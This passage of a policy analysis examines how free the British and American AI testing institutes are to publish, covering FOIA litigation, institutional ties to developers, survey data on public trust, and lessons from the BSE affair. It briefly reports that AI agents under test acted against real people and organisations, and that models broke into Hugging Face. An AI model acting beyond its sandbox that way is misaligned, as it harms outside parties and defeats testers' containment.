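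These arguments support secret benchmarks and a better-connected CAISI, but they don't explain why CAISI had to stop publishing altogether. The order's classified process covers cyber capabilities, while CAISI also tests for risks such as chemical weapons and had been publishing unclassified assessments for some time. Officials could have kept publishing the parts that were safe to release, as AISI does. Giving CAISI more prominence inside the government also doesn't help outsiders learn what the tests found.

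Critics offer a more troubling explanation. The Associated Press reported fears that the White House might politicise the centre's work, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. It gave no example of an altered finding. The second fear is also hard to square with OpenAI's actions. The company held discussions with the administration about preserving CAISI's power, according to the Journal, and published a proposal in June to give it more resources and responsibilities. A simpler explanation is that security officials prefer secrecy and had more influence over testing after the order.

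### The freedom-of-information case

The administration has kept both the rules and the results of its new process secret. According to Semafor, it told a handful of technology companies in August that it would not publish the framework for voluntary reviews and that it planned to hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. Some people in the industry worried that companies absent from the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

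Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, tried to obtain the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to a list of exemptions. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), dated 7 August, sought the full text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part or considered for it, and the legal authority behind it, but no test results. It also asked about the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws.

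Protect Democracy sued Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office and the Commerce and Treasury departments on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Allen, writing for the group, argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. This is formally incorrect, because the order disclaims any power to license models, but the government has other means of persuasion. The June export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days after the order, and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's request. After that, a developer may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

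Protect Democracy asked for a court order by the end of September covering everything unclassified. A White House spokesperson replied, in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

In its first response, the government had handed over 132 pages by 15 September, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as almost entirely redacted. The pages showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but revealed little else. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record in a joint filing with the government the same day.

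On 30 October Cairncross's office, writing on behalf of four of the agencies involved, refused to release anything in those categories. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the agreement reached in September. The government did have to supply an index describing each record, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised.

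| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

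The case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages, because they identify organisations with early access to models that are unusually good at hacking, and a thief would find that list useful. The government also says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that developers submitted.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework itself. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to "hide how the program works". Officials had also defended the secrecy partly because the document was still evolving, but a published version could carry a date. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similarly modest request in September, asking for the "parameters of the process" in a letter reported by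 Semafor.

When asked about its legal authority, the government cited the draft executive order as the record covering that subject, then withheld the draft as privileged. The published order invokes the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, which is the usual wording and explains very little.

A judge may order some of this released. American courts have long held that agencies can't use the exemption for internal deliberation to keep "secret law", meaning rules they actually apply. It is debatable whether a voluntary framework counts as secret law. National security is a separate ground for withholding the framework, and courts usually defer to agencies about it. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. For now, outsiders cannot find out what the government's review of an American model involves.

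### AISI's position inside the British government

AISI has no statute of its own. Ministers can change its research, budget and parent department without an Act of Parliament. They have changed all three, most recently by moving it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office.

AISI's staff must follow civil service rules. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts when they advise ministers, which protects the honesty of AISI's private advice. It also forbids them to disclose official information without authority. An AISI researcher with an alarming result must therefore tell ministers about it, but may not tell the public if ministers refuse permission. There seems to be no published rule on who approves AISI's reports or how long a minister may hold one back.

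Britain has given some official bodies much more protection. A 2011 act gives the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes forecasts that chancellors of the exchequer often dislike, "complete discretion" over how it performs its main duty and a legal right to the government information it needs. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, promised to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which would have put some distance between it and ministers. But two years later the institute was in the prime minister's department.

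When Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, fifteen months after its launch, the government also dropped bias from its remit without a vote in Parliament.

There was a reasonable case for leaving bias out of the institute's remit. Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection, and a small institute can't study everything. If Kyle's assurance that the work would not change was true, the institute had probably not been doing much research on bias anyway. But control over the remit also gives ministers discreet control over publication. If nobody at the institute has the job of studying racial bias in hiring software, a minister who would dislike a report on it doesn't need to suppress one.

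The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives outsiders some help because it applies to the Cabinet Office, but its exemptions for national security, commercial interests and policy formulation could together cover most of what AISI does. Britain is not obviously more open than the United States in this respect; the difference in 2026 was in what each government let its institute publish.

### Two publications that AISI might have preferred to avoid

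In August 2026, while Congress was asking about CAISI's silence, AISI published a report that AI agents being tested had acted against real people and organisations. The October follow-up included an update on AISI's repairs.

This was awkward to admit because AISI is responsible for containing the models it tests, and ministers had spent nearly three years describing it as the competent party. The report also gave developers a defensible reason to hesitate before sharing their next model. AISI depends on their goodwill, and in September it lost early access to some new models, though nobody has publicly linked this to the incident.

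AISI's admission is impressive, but less so because the incident would have been hard to keep quiet. Once a test affects people outside the laboratory, one of them may complain or call a newspaper, and a government that has said nothing then looks much worse. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so AISI was not the first tester to lose control of a test. These reasons alone might have led a cautious press officer to recommend disclosure. Still, plenty of organisations in that position have said as little as possible, and AISI returned to the subject in October when it could have let the matter drop. Its account of the repairs deserves somewhat less weight than the admission, because any organisation has an interest in saying it has fixed its mistakes.

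In its letter of 30 November 2026, AISI warned that AI capabilities could outpace oversight. This was potentially more uncomfortable for the government, because ministers had told the public for years that testing was a reason for confidence, and the body that does the testing was now saying, in effect, that testing might not keep up. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for the letter to be published, and the government promised standards afterwards.

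Burnham's request is good evidence that he was willing to let the public read a warning from his own officials, but weaker evidence that AISI is independent. An independent body would have published the letter without his asking, whether or not he liked it. The request does not show what would have happened to a letter he disliked.

Burnham may also have had little reason to dislike the letter. He has called for a clear line on AI, and an expert warning helps a prime minister who wants to draw one. A more telling case would be a report that a new safeguard the government had just announced did not work, or that a developer building a large data centre in Britain had ignored AISI's warnings. Ministers have not published any such report, if AISI has written one.

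Burnham did not necessarily act cynically. He could have kept the letter private and still used its contents to argue for new rules, and publishing it gave his opponents something to quote if he then did too little.

### Ties to developers

Like ministers, AI developers have an interest in what the institutes publish, and the two groups know each other well.

Much of this is unavoidable, because few people know how to test the most capable models and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. People also move from the institutes to the companies, as Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, did when she joined Anthropic in 2025. An institute that refused to hire anyone who had worked for these companies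 would be more independent but much less able to find flaws in their models.

These moves between institutes and developers carry a subtler risk than bribery. A researcher who hopes to work for a developer in two years may soften a criticism, perhaps without noticing. Former colleagues may also give one another the benefit of the doubt. An outsider can't see either effect in a published report, which is one more reason for reports to include numbers.

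Past employment can also give politicians a pretext for removing a director. The director whom the White House removed in April had worked for Anthropic, and a government could reasonably worry about putting him in charge of testing his former employer's models. But it could have kept him away from those tests instead of removing him. If the officials who blamed the feud were right, the administration was punishing a company rather than protecting the centre from a conflict of interest. That would also harm CAISI's independence, because every later director would know what had happened to him.

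Sunak's case is more visible. In October 2025 he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and said he would give the money to a charity he had founded with his wife. The body that then reviewed such appointments told him not to lobby the British government for these companies until July 2026, two years after he left office. When he repeated his homework argument to The New York Times in 2026, he was defending a testing institute he had created, which examines a company he had since begun to advise. He first made the argument in 2023, long before anyone paid him for advice about AI, so there is no reason to think the job changed his mind.

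There has also been concern in Parliament about a former adviser's lobbying role. That concern does not establish misconduct, and people who leave government need other work. A company that hires a former adviser mostly gains knowledge of how officials think, who makes the decisions and which arguments have failed before, which can be valuable even if none of it is confidential. The public has no equivalent adviser. The effect of such hires would be easier to judge if AISI published its contacts with developers' representatives.

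AISI's funding puts it in a fairly strong position, because taxpayers pay for its testing and it does not depend on fees from the companies it examines. Its research is a partial exception. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund AISI launched in 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under control, and OpenAI promised £5.6m in February 2026. The money goes to outside researchers rather than AISI's testers, so it is unlikely to soften a test result directly. But it does give AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the donors, and OpenAI's contribution exceeds a month of AISI's entire budget.

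In the United States the more important tie is political. When security officials wanted more control over testing, OpenAI was among those defending CAISI. Developers may prefer a familiar civilian tester to an intelligence agency that could slow their releases, and their help might save the centre. But a tester that needs OpenAI's support to survive has a reason to avoid publishing an unflattering report about the company, even if the White House were to allow it.

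### Why unwelcome publications count, and what they depend on

Publishing something unwelcome makes an institute more credible, because an institute that publishes only convenient results would be unlikely to do so. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that an institute can publish freely and that somebody controls what it publishes. If a free institute has an 80% chance of publishing something unwelcome in a given year and a controlled one has a 10% chance, one such publication should raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the institute is free from 50% to about 89%.

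That figure assumes that the publication was unwelcome to whoever had the power to stop it. If that person wanted it published, a controlled institute might release it 60% of the time, and the same outsider should end up at only 57%, barely above where he started. The August incident report is closer to an unwelcome publication, because AISI and ministers both had something to lose from it. The November letter may be closer to a welcome one. A critical assessment of a Chinese model is almost no evidence that CAISI could publish one of an American model.

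Credibility gained this way also makes good news more believable. When AISI reports that a developer's safeguards have improved, a reader who remembers the incident report has some reason to think AISI would also have reported a decline. CAISI can't currently give its readers the same reason for trust. Even if it has tested every leading American model and found them all sound, the public can't distinguish that result from a suppressed bad one.

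The British record is limited because it describes how particular ministers behaved. If the outsider who reached 89% thinks there is a 30% chance that the next prime minister will want to control AISI's publications, his confidence that AISI will still be free under that prime minister falls to about 62%, although nothing about AISI or its staff has changed. He might reasonably want a higher figure before relying on a tester for years, as a hospital or a legislature has to.

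CAISI's history suggests that this discount should not be small. In late 2024 it looked like an institute that published detailed reports on leading American models within weeks of their release. Eighteen months later, officials could apparently end its public assessments with an instruction, because the earlier reports had not obliged it to write more. AISI has published more than CAISI and has been franker about its own failures, but it has no better legal protection. If a future prime minister received a letter like that of 30 November and did not ask for it to be published, the people who wrote it would have no right to publish it, and the public might never learn that it existed.

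## Whether official testing raises public trust

When DSIT renamed AISI in February 2025, it predicted that the institute's work would raise public confidence in AI. No published study seems to have measured whether it did. Most of the many surveys about AI measure whether people want it tested or whom they would trust to test it. Neither shows whether hearing about a test would make people trust AI more. Someone could strongly want testing, think the government should do it, and feel no more reassured on hearing that the government has tested a model. They might even become more worried if the news was how they first learned of the danger.

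### Whether people want AI tested

Large majorities support official testing of AI in every country where pollsters have asked about it in recent surveys. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. It found that 89% supported making companies publish the safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before deployment. Eighty percent would let the federal government block a risky system.

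These figures probably overstate how settled people's views are. The published answers on disclosure range from strong support to strong opposition, with no "not sure", so they include people who had never thought about the matter. The same survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. On that question, people could say they weren't familiar enough with the situation, and 56% did.

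AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June about something close to CAISI's work. The question said that the government had been working with companies so that its experts could test the most advanced models before release, and gave an argument for and against. Support was 59%, with 23% opposed and 18% unsure. When voters had to choose between compulsory and voluntary review, 65% chose compulsory and 22% chose voluntary, which is the current US arrangement. AIPI campaigns for AI regulation, and its question mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which may have raised support.

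The best British survey is by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. It surveyed 3,513 people (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025) in November 2024, using a probability panel, which recruits people at random instead of letting them volunteer (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). In the full report, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm, a power AISI does not have (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI*, 2025).

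A year later, in December 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults for *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026). Asked to choose between two statements, 78% chose the one saying that government should have powers to investigate, audit and, if necessary, halt risky AI systems, and 10% chose the one saying that Britain should trust the leading companies to manage safety voluntarily. This is fairly good evidence, because forcing a choice between two positions reduces survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever they read.

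Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study, and 70% said AI needed regulation.

All this is evidence of demand. A minister could reasonably cite it to justify funding AISI, but not to show that the funding has raised public trust. It may even count slightly against that claim, because people who want compulsory review may not find a voluntary test very reassuring.

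### Whom people want to do the testing

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, asked Americans who should run safety tests before AI systems are released. In response, 72% said independent experts should, 48% said the government and 37% said each company (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) also found that Americans trusted independent experts far more than government or industry to provide oversight, but Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, so this finding supports its position.

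An institute like AISI could fit in more than one place on such a list, because its staff are experts who are independent of the developers but work for the government. AISI starts with the support of nearly three quarters of the public if people think of its staff as independent experts, but only about half if people think of them as civil servants, at least on the American figures.

Stone's survey asked how favourably people viewed various institutions, and its results suggest that the British public doesn't yet see AISI as an independent watchdog. The last column below is calculated from the published figures and leaves out people with no opinion.

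| Institution | Favourable | Unfavourable | No opinion | Favourable, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulators | 50% | 24% | 26% | 68% |
| AISI | 19% | 27% | 54% | 41% |
| AI technology companies | 30% | 54% | 16% | 36% |

Obscurity explains only part of AISI's poor net score. Stone attributes the score to obscurity more than hostility, since more people had no opinion of AISI than of any other institution on the list. That explains why so few people like AISI, but not why more people dislike it than like it. Among people with an opinion, AISI did only slightly better than the companies it tests. Most of these people had probably never read anything AISI wrote and were reacting to the "AI" in its name. This may have hurt its score, since seven in ten people in the same survey were more concerned than excited about AI.

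People may also have been reacting to the government. Stone found that 80% did not trust the British government to control AI, and 48% said they did not trust it at all. He also cites Ada Lovelace Institute polling from September 2025, in which 84% of 1,928 adults were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public interest. AISI's move into the Cabinet Office brought it closer to a government that many people distrust.

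Fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), and trust has fallen since 2024 on a range of major issues. A later AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

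People who distrust the government may distrust the companies more. In Verasight's survey, 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, and 16% would leave the decision to the company. In a CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026 (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), Americans wanted companies and government to manage AI together. British people gave a similar answer in the 2024 survey, where 58% thought an independent regulator should be among those most responsible for safe use and 58% said the same of the companies developing AI. Those under 45 tended to favour companies, and those over 55 favoured regulators.

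In the United States, whether official testing raises public trust may also depend on who is president. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI. AIPI found that 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing, though this smaller gap could be mostly chance, since each group had only about 350 people. But Democrats were more likely to support making review compulsory, by 70% to 62%. Some Democrats may support official testing but dislike the officials in charge of it. If so, CAISI's public standing could rise among one party's supporters and fall among the other's whenever a new party wins the presidency.

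A trusted institute might not do much to quiet demands for regulation either. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People with more trust in government were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those with more trust in AI companies were less likely to. This correlation may only mean that people who view government favourably want more of it. But ministers should probably not count on public trust in AISI to reduce the pressure for a law.

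### How many people have heard of an institute

News that an institute has tested a model is unlikely to affect many people who have never heard of the institute. No published survey seems to have asked Americans whether they have heard of CAISI. The closest measure for AISI is Stone's survey, in which 54% had no opinion of it. That figure is only a rough guide to awareness, since some of those people will have known the name and some who gave an opinion will not have. Awareness may also have risen since the survey, which took place before AISI's work on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra made the news.

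Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey of 2,010 adults conducted between 20 and 28 January 2026, soon after the Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute. Only 9% had heard anything about the announcements on the institute or the National AI Plan, and among people over 60 it was 2%. Even these figures may overstate awareness. Before either was named, only 4% of respondents said they had noticed the government announcing anything about AI in the past few months, and more than a third of those could not say what it was.

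AISI is surely better known than the Australian institute, which was brand new. But the institutes are still far less well known than AI itself, the technology they are supposed to make people comfortable with. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 96% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot.

Respondents to the Australian survey then read that the institute would strengthen the country's ability to keep people safe from AI by building expertise, coordinating responses to risks and supporting regulators. Of these respondents, 57% thought the approach would be effective, though only 12% chose "very effective". Most had only just learned of the institute, and they weren't told how many staff it would have or whether it could stop anything, so the majority's favourable view was based on its stated aims.

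This suggests that an unknown institute can win goodwill with little effort, which could encourage governments but is less welcome to anyone who wants goodwill to depend on the institute's work. The survey also had no comparison group, so people might have approved just as readily of any official body meant to keep them safe.

General trust in AI doesn't seem to have changed much. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), the next edition of the study with the question about testers, surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026 and found that trust was still low, although use of AI and self-reported knowledge of it had both risen over the year. Either any reassurance from CAISI's testing was too small to show up, or bad news about AI cancelled it out. A trend in a national survey can't show which explanation is right.

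### What labels and audits do

Only an experiment can show whether learning about an official test changes people's trust. Researchers would have to tell some people about the test, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups. Survey experiments are a small part of the research on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works in this field. Nearly 60% used ordinary surveys, and 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments on a wide range of topics.

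Some surveys ask people to predict how they would react. The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, and let them choose several answers. The most common were laws and regulation, chosen by 72%, up from 62% two years earlier, and the ability to appeal against an AI's decision, chosen by 65%. In the 2023 edition of the Melbourne and KPMG study, about three in four people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had assurance mechanisms such as independent verification.

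These answers are weak evidence about effects, because people are poor at predicting their feelings and because those who want Parliament to pass an AI law have a reason to say it would make them more comfortable. The British figure is also about laws, whereas AISI's voluntary testing was meant to work without them. In *Great (public) expectations*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2025) argues that making AI "safe before sale" is essential to public confidence. She may be right, but that would support a licensing system more than AISI as it stands.

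In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues published one of the earlier experiments on AI labels. They interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, chosen to match census figures, about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label came from a Swiss foundation, not a government, and companies get it only after an outside audit. It significantly increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them. The effect was larger when the stakes were higher, which is promising for institutes that test for catastrophic risks. However, interviewees thought a label could settle worries about privacy and data protection more easily than worries about performance. State institutes mostly test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, so a label based on their findings may do less to reassure people.

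A 2024 experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, *In Seal We Trust?*, found that seals of trust generally made no difference to how much people trusted an AI system. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers measured trust in the issuer rather than assigning it at random, so some people may simply trust everything, including seals and AI systems. But if the result holds, the issuer matters more than the seal. A seal might do almost nothing to raise trust if half the public has no opinion about the institution that issued it, and little more if people associate the seal with the British government, which 80% don't trust to control AI.

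The two studies reached different results on whether a label alone raises trust, possibly because of small differences in design. Neither tested whether people would notice an unfavourable label, because both compared a favourable label with no label. They therefore couldn't distinguish participants who trusted any official-looking badge from those who had thought carefully about the audit behind it.

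In a 2011 study of online "trust" certificates, Benjamin Edelman used independent safety data to compare websites with and without the seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of this kind. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. Visitors who felt safer on seeing the seal were therefore misled, even though it was genuine.

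Explaining the process behind a label may raise public trust more than the label alone. TechRound describes research on Magic Notes, an AI tool used in British social care, in which support rose as people learned how the tool worked and how it was reviewed. This is weak evidence at best, because people learned about both together, so their effects can't be separated, and one person quoted in the article works for the company that sells the tool.

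The effect of reassuring messages may also fade. Stone had people rate the persuasiveness of five policy messages from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages that offered a hopeful vision without saying who was responsible or what they would do scored well while people listened, but their ratings collapsed when people thought about them. The messages that did best named an actor, a consequence and a remedy. Persuasiveness isn't the same as trust, and these messages were about policy rather than tests. Still, the finding is mildly discouraging for a minister who wants to reassure people by saying only that the country's experts are working on the problem.

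### What candour does

An institute has to decide how much bad news and doubt to publish. Officials often fear that candour will frighten people. Two large sets of experiments suggest that this fear is partly justified but somewhat exaggerated.

In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues studied communication about COVID-19 vaccines in representative samples totaling more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They randomly assigned people to read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine or open information, which disclosed either its good features or its bad ones. Openness about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

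The vague message is the closest of the three to a spokesperson's remark that AISI has tested a model. If the finding carries over, officials who mention a test without giving its result fail to reassure people and also damage AISI's credibility. A frank report of a bad result would make people warier of the model and more trusting of the institute. That is a sensible response, and it would be good for AISI but not for a government that wants more people to use AI.

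The vaccine findings may not apply to AI testing, for several reasons. Health authorities recommend vaccines, while AISI doesn't recommend anything. Vaccination was also a personal decision, and by 2021 people had been preoccupied with the pandemic for a year. Most people have no decision to make about whether a model can attack a company network, and such an attack could harm them even if they never use the model. A frank warning about a risk they can't avoid might leave them feeling helpless, with little goodwill towards the institute that issued it.

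Even a good test result can be uncertain. In five experiments published in 2020, with 5,780 participants in total, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust. One experiment took place on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. They noticed the uncertainty when the text mentioned it, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that drop occurred when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the figure could be higher or lower, while a numerical range reduced trust little or not at all.

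AISI could already apply this finding to some of its results. It reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts are treated as independent, a standard 95% range for the underlying success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. That range is very wide, but the experiments suggest that publishing it would hardly reduce trust in AISI.

But nobody can put a numerical range on AISI's most important uncertainties, such as the chance that a more skilled tester would have found a dangerous capability, or how a model would perform against defenders it never faced. AISI has to express these uncertainties in words, and in the experiments, verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust somewhat. An immigration figure is still useful if it is slightly wrong, but a reader who learns that a test might have missed the danger altogether could reasonably conclude that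 the test is not much use to her.

Institutes also have to consider that someone else may reveal what they don't disclose. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI in their work. Those who disclosed it lost trust, whether or not they had to disclose it, but those exposed by a third party lost more. The experiments studied the use of AI, not its testing. If official testers are judged in the same way, AISI was wise to report its own runaway agents in August 2026 before anyone else did, even though the disclosure would have reduced trust in it.

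In a laboratory game, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that many people were not sceptical enough of silence unless they repeatedly saw how wrong they had been. In the game, published in 2021, one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and kept quiet about low ones, so the guessers should have treated silence as a sign of a low number, but without that repeated feedback many guessed too high.

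Grossman's and Milgrom's theories about silence therefore describe experienced buyers better than the general public. People who buy the same fruit every week learn to be suspicious of boxes they can't see into. Hardly anyone gets such practice with AI models, because a missing test result seldom comes out later, and when it does, few people remember that it was missing.

### An experiment that would separate labels from evidence

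People who say they trust a model more after hearing about a test may be responding to an official body's involvement or to the test's result and quality. Test labels are useful to a government in both cases, but only the second kind of trust protects the public. The two kinds are easy to confuse because a strong test with a good result should increase trust whichever one people are responding to.

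A researcher could separate them by randomly varying who did the testing, what they found, and how much participants learn about it. The tester could be the developer, a government institute or a university group with no ties to either. Each participant would read a short news story about an imaginary new model. Some would learn only that a test had taken place. Others would also read the result, good or bad. A third group would read the result and the test conditions, either six weeks with full access or two days with very little. A comparison group would read the same story with no mention of a test.

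| What the participant reads | Trust in the model, if people follow the label | Trust in the model, if people follow the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A test took place | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Good result, two-day test | Rises | Rises slightly |
| Good result, six-week test | Rises by the same amount | Rises much more |
| Bad result, six-week test | Rises or stays the same | Falls sharply |

With three testers, there are 21 versions of the story, plus the comparison group. Suppose participants estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that the model has a serious flaw, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. To detect a difference of five points between any two versions, the researcher would need about 390 people for each, or roughly 8,600 in all. Petersen and colleagues had a larger sample than that. By combining the answers for all three testers, the researcher could detect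 a difference of about three points between a good result from a short test and one from a long test, the most important comparison in the table.

The researcher should ask separately about trust in the tester. In the vaccine experiments, bad news about a vaccine made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the authority. A single question about "trust in AI" could not separate these two effects. It would also help to ask which dangers participants thought the testers had looked for, in case a cybersecurity test made them worry less about unrelated risks, such as losing their jobs.

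A survey panel pays people to read things they would normally skip, so this design would exaggerate every effect. A field experiment on a news website, like the one van der Bles and colleagues ran with the BBC, would be more realistic. A few months later, the researcher could also tell some participants that a newspaper had found a flaw in the model, and see whether those who had read a frank account of the test forgave the tester more readily. AISI employs people who study how AI changes opinions and could design these studies well, but someone outside the government should run them.

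Most people would probably respond partly to the fact that a model had been officially tested and partly to the test results. If just mentioning a test raised trust almost as much as a detailed good result, ministers would gain little from letting AISI publish the details, but would have an obvious reason to keep mentioning the tests.

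## How earlier official testers gained or lost public confidence

Governments have tested food, aircraft, cars and factories for much longer than AI, so some of that testing has a long enough record to judge. British officials lost the public's confidence over beef. Regulators in other countries lost confidence in American officials over the Boeing 737 MAX. Crash testers gained influence over carmakers by publishing simple ratings. An experiment in India made pollution auditors much more honest, mainly by changing how they were assigned work and paid.

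### British beef and the campaign of reassurance

Vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in British cattle in late 1986. Officials kept quiet about it for about six months, an embargo that an official inquiry later said "should not have occurred", according to The Independent. Scientists at the agriculture ministry reasonably but wrongly thought that cattle had caught the disease from sheep with scrapie, a similar illness that had never seemed to harm people.

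In 1989 a government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans from BSE to be remote, but added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong. For years, ministers and officials cited this conclusion as if it were settled science and said little about the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat beef safely. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef", a statement he later called a mistake (BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000)).

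Less than four months later, on 20 March 1996, Dorrell told the House of Commons that scientists had found a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten people. They had most likely caught it from cattle with BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef within a week. In Britain, 178 people are known to have died of the new disease.

The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not lied about BSE, because ministers believed the risk to humans was remote. They were preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction", and the inquiry concluded that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When ministers announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

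The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* gave protecting beef exports as another motive. However, the inquiry found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. If that is right, honest people caused most of the damage by trying to keep the public calm.

The BSE Inquiry found that the British government had not concealed the growing evidence that BSE was unlike scrapie, but had never told the public that transmission to humans now seemed more likely. Anyone who followed the research could have noticed the change, but most people relied on ministers, whose message stayed the same.

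The government also did not always explain, when it told people that beef was safe, that it was thought safe because slaughterhouses had to remove the brain, spinal cord and other parts most likely to carry the disease, Lord Phillips said, as The Independent reported. Officials also failed to tell the people who carried out and enforced these precautions about the possible danger. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat. Slaughtermen who had heard that BSE couldn't hurt anyone had little reason to be careful, so the reassurance may have made beef more dangerous.

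### A legal power to publish

Parliament created the Food Standards Agency in 1999, while the inquiry was still under way. The agency took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, which had also looked after farmers' interests.

Section 19 of the *Food Standards Act 1999* lets the agency publish its advice to ministers, the results of its monitoring, and any other information it holds, "whatever its source". The agency must weigh confidentiality against the public interest and obey data protection law and any statute that forbids a particular disclosure, but no other prohibition on publication applies. According to the Act's explanatory notes, this power would be important to the agency's influence and independence, even though ministers could still reject its advice. A minister in Dorrell's position could still say that beef was safe, but the agency could publish advice that it might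 not be.

Under the act, the agency "may" publish its advice, so a timid agency could withhold anything awkward. Ministers can also take subjects away from it, as they did in 2010, when they moved nutrition policy in England to the health department. In the agency's own surveys, most people who know something about it say they trust it. It is hard to say how much of this trust is due to section 19, because Britain has also had no food scandal as deadly since BSE. Section 19 still gives the agency a protection that AISI lacks.

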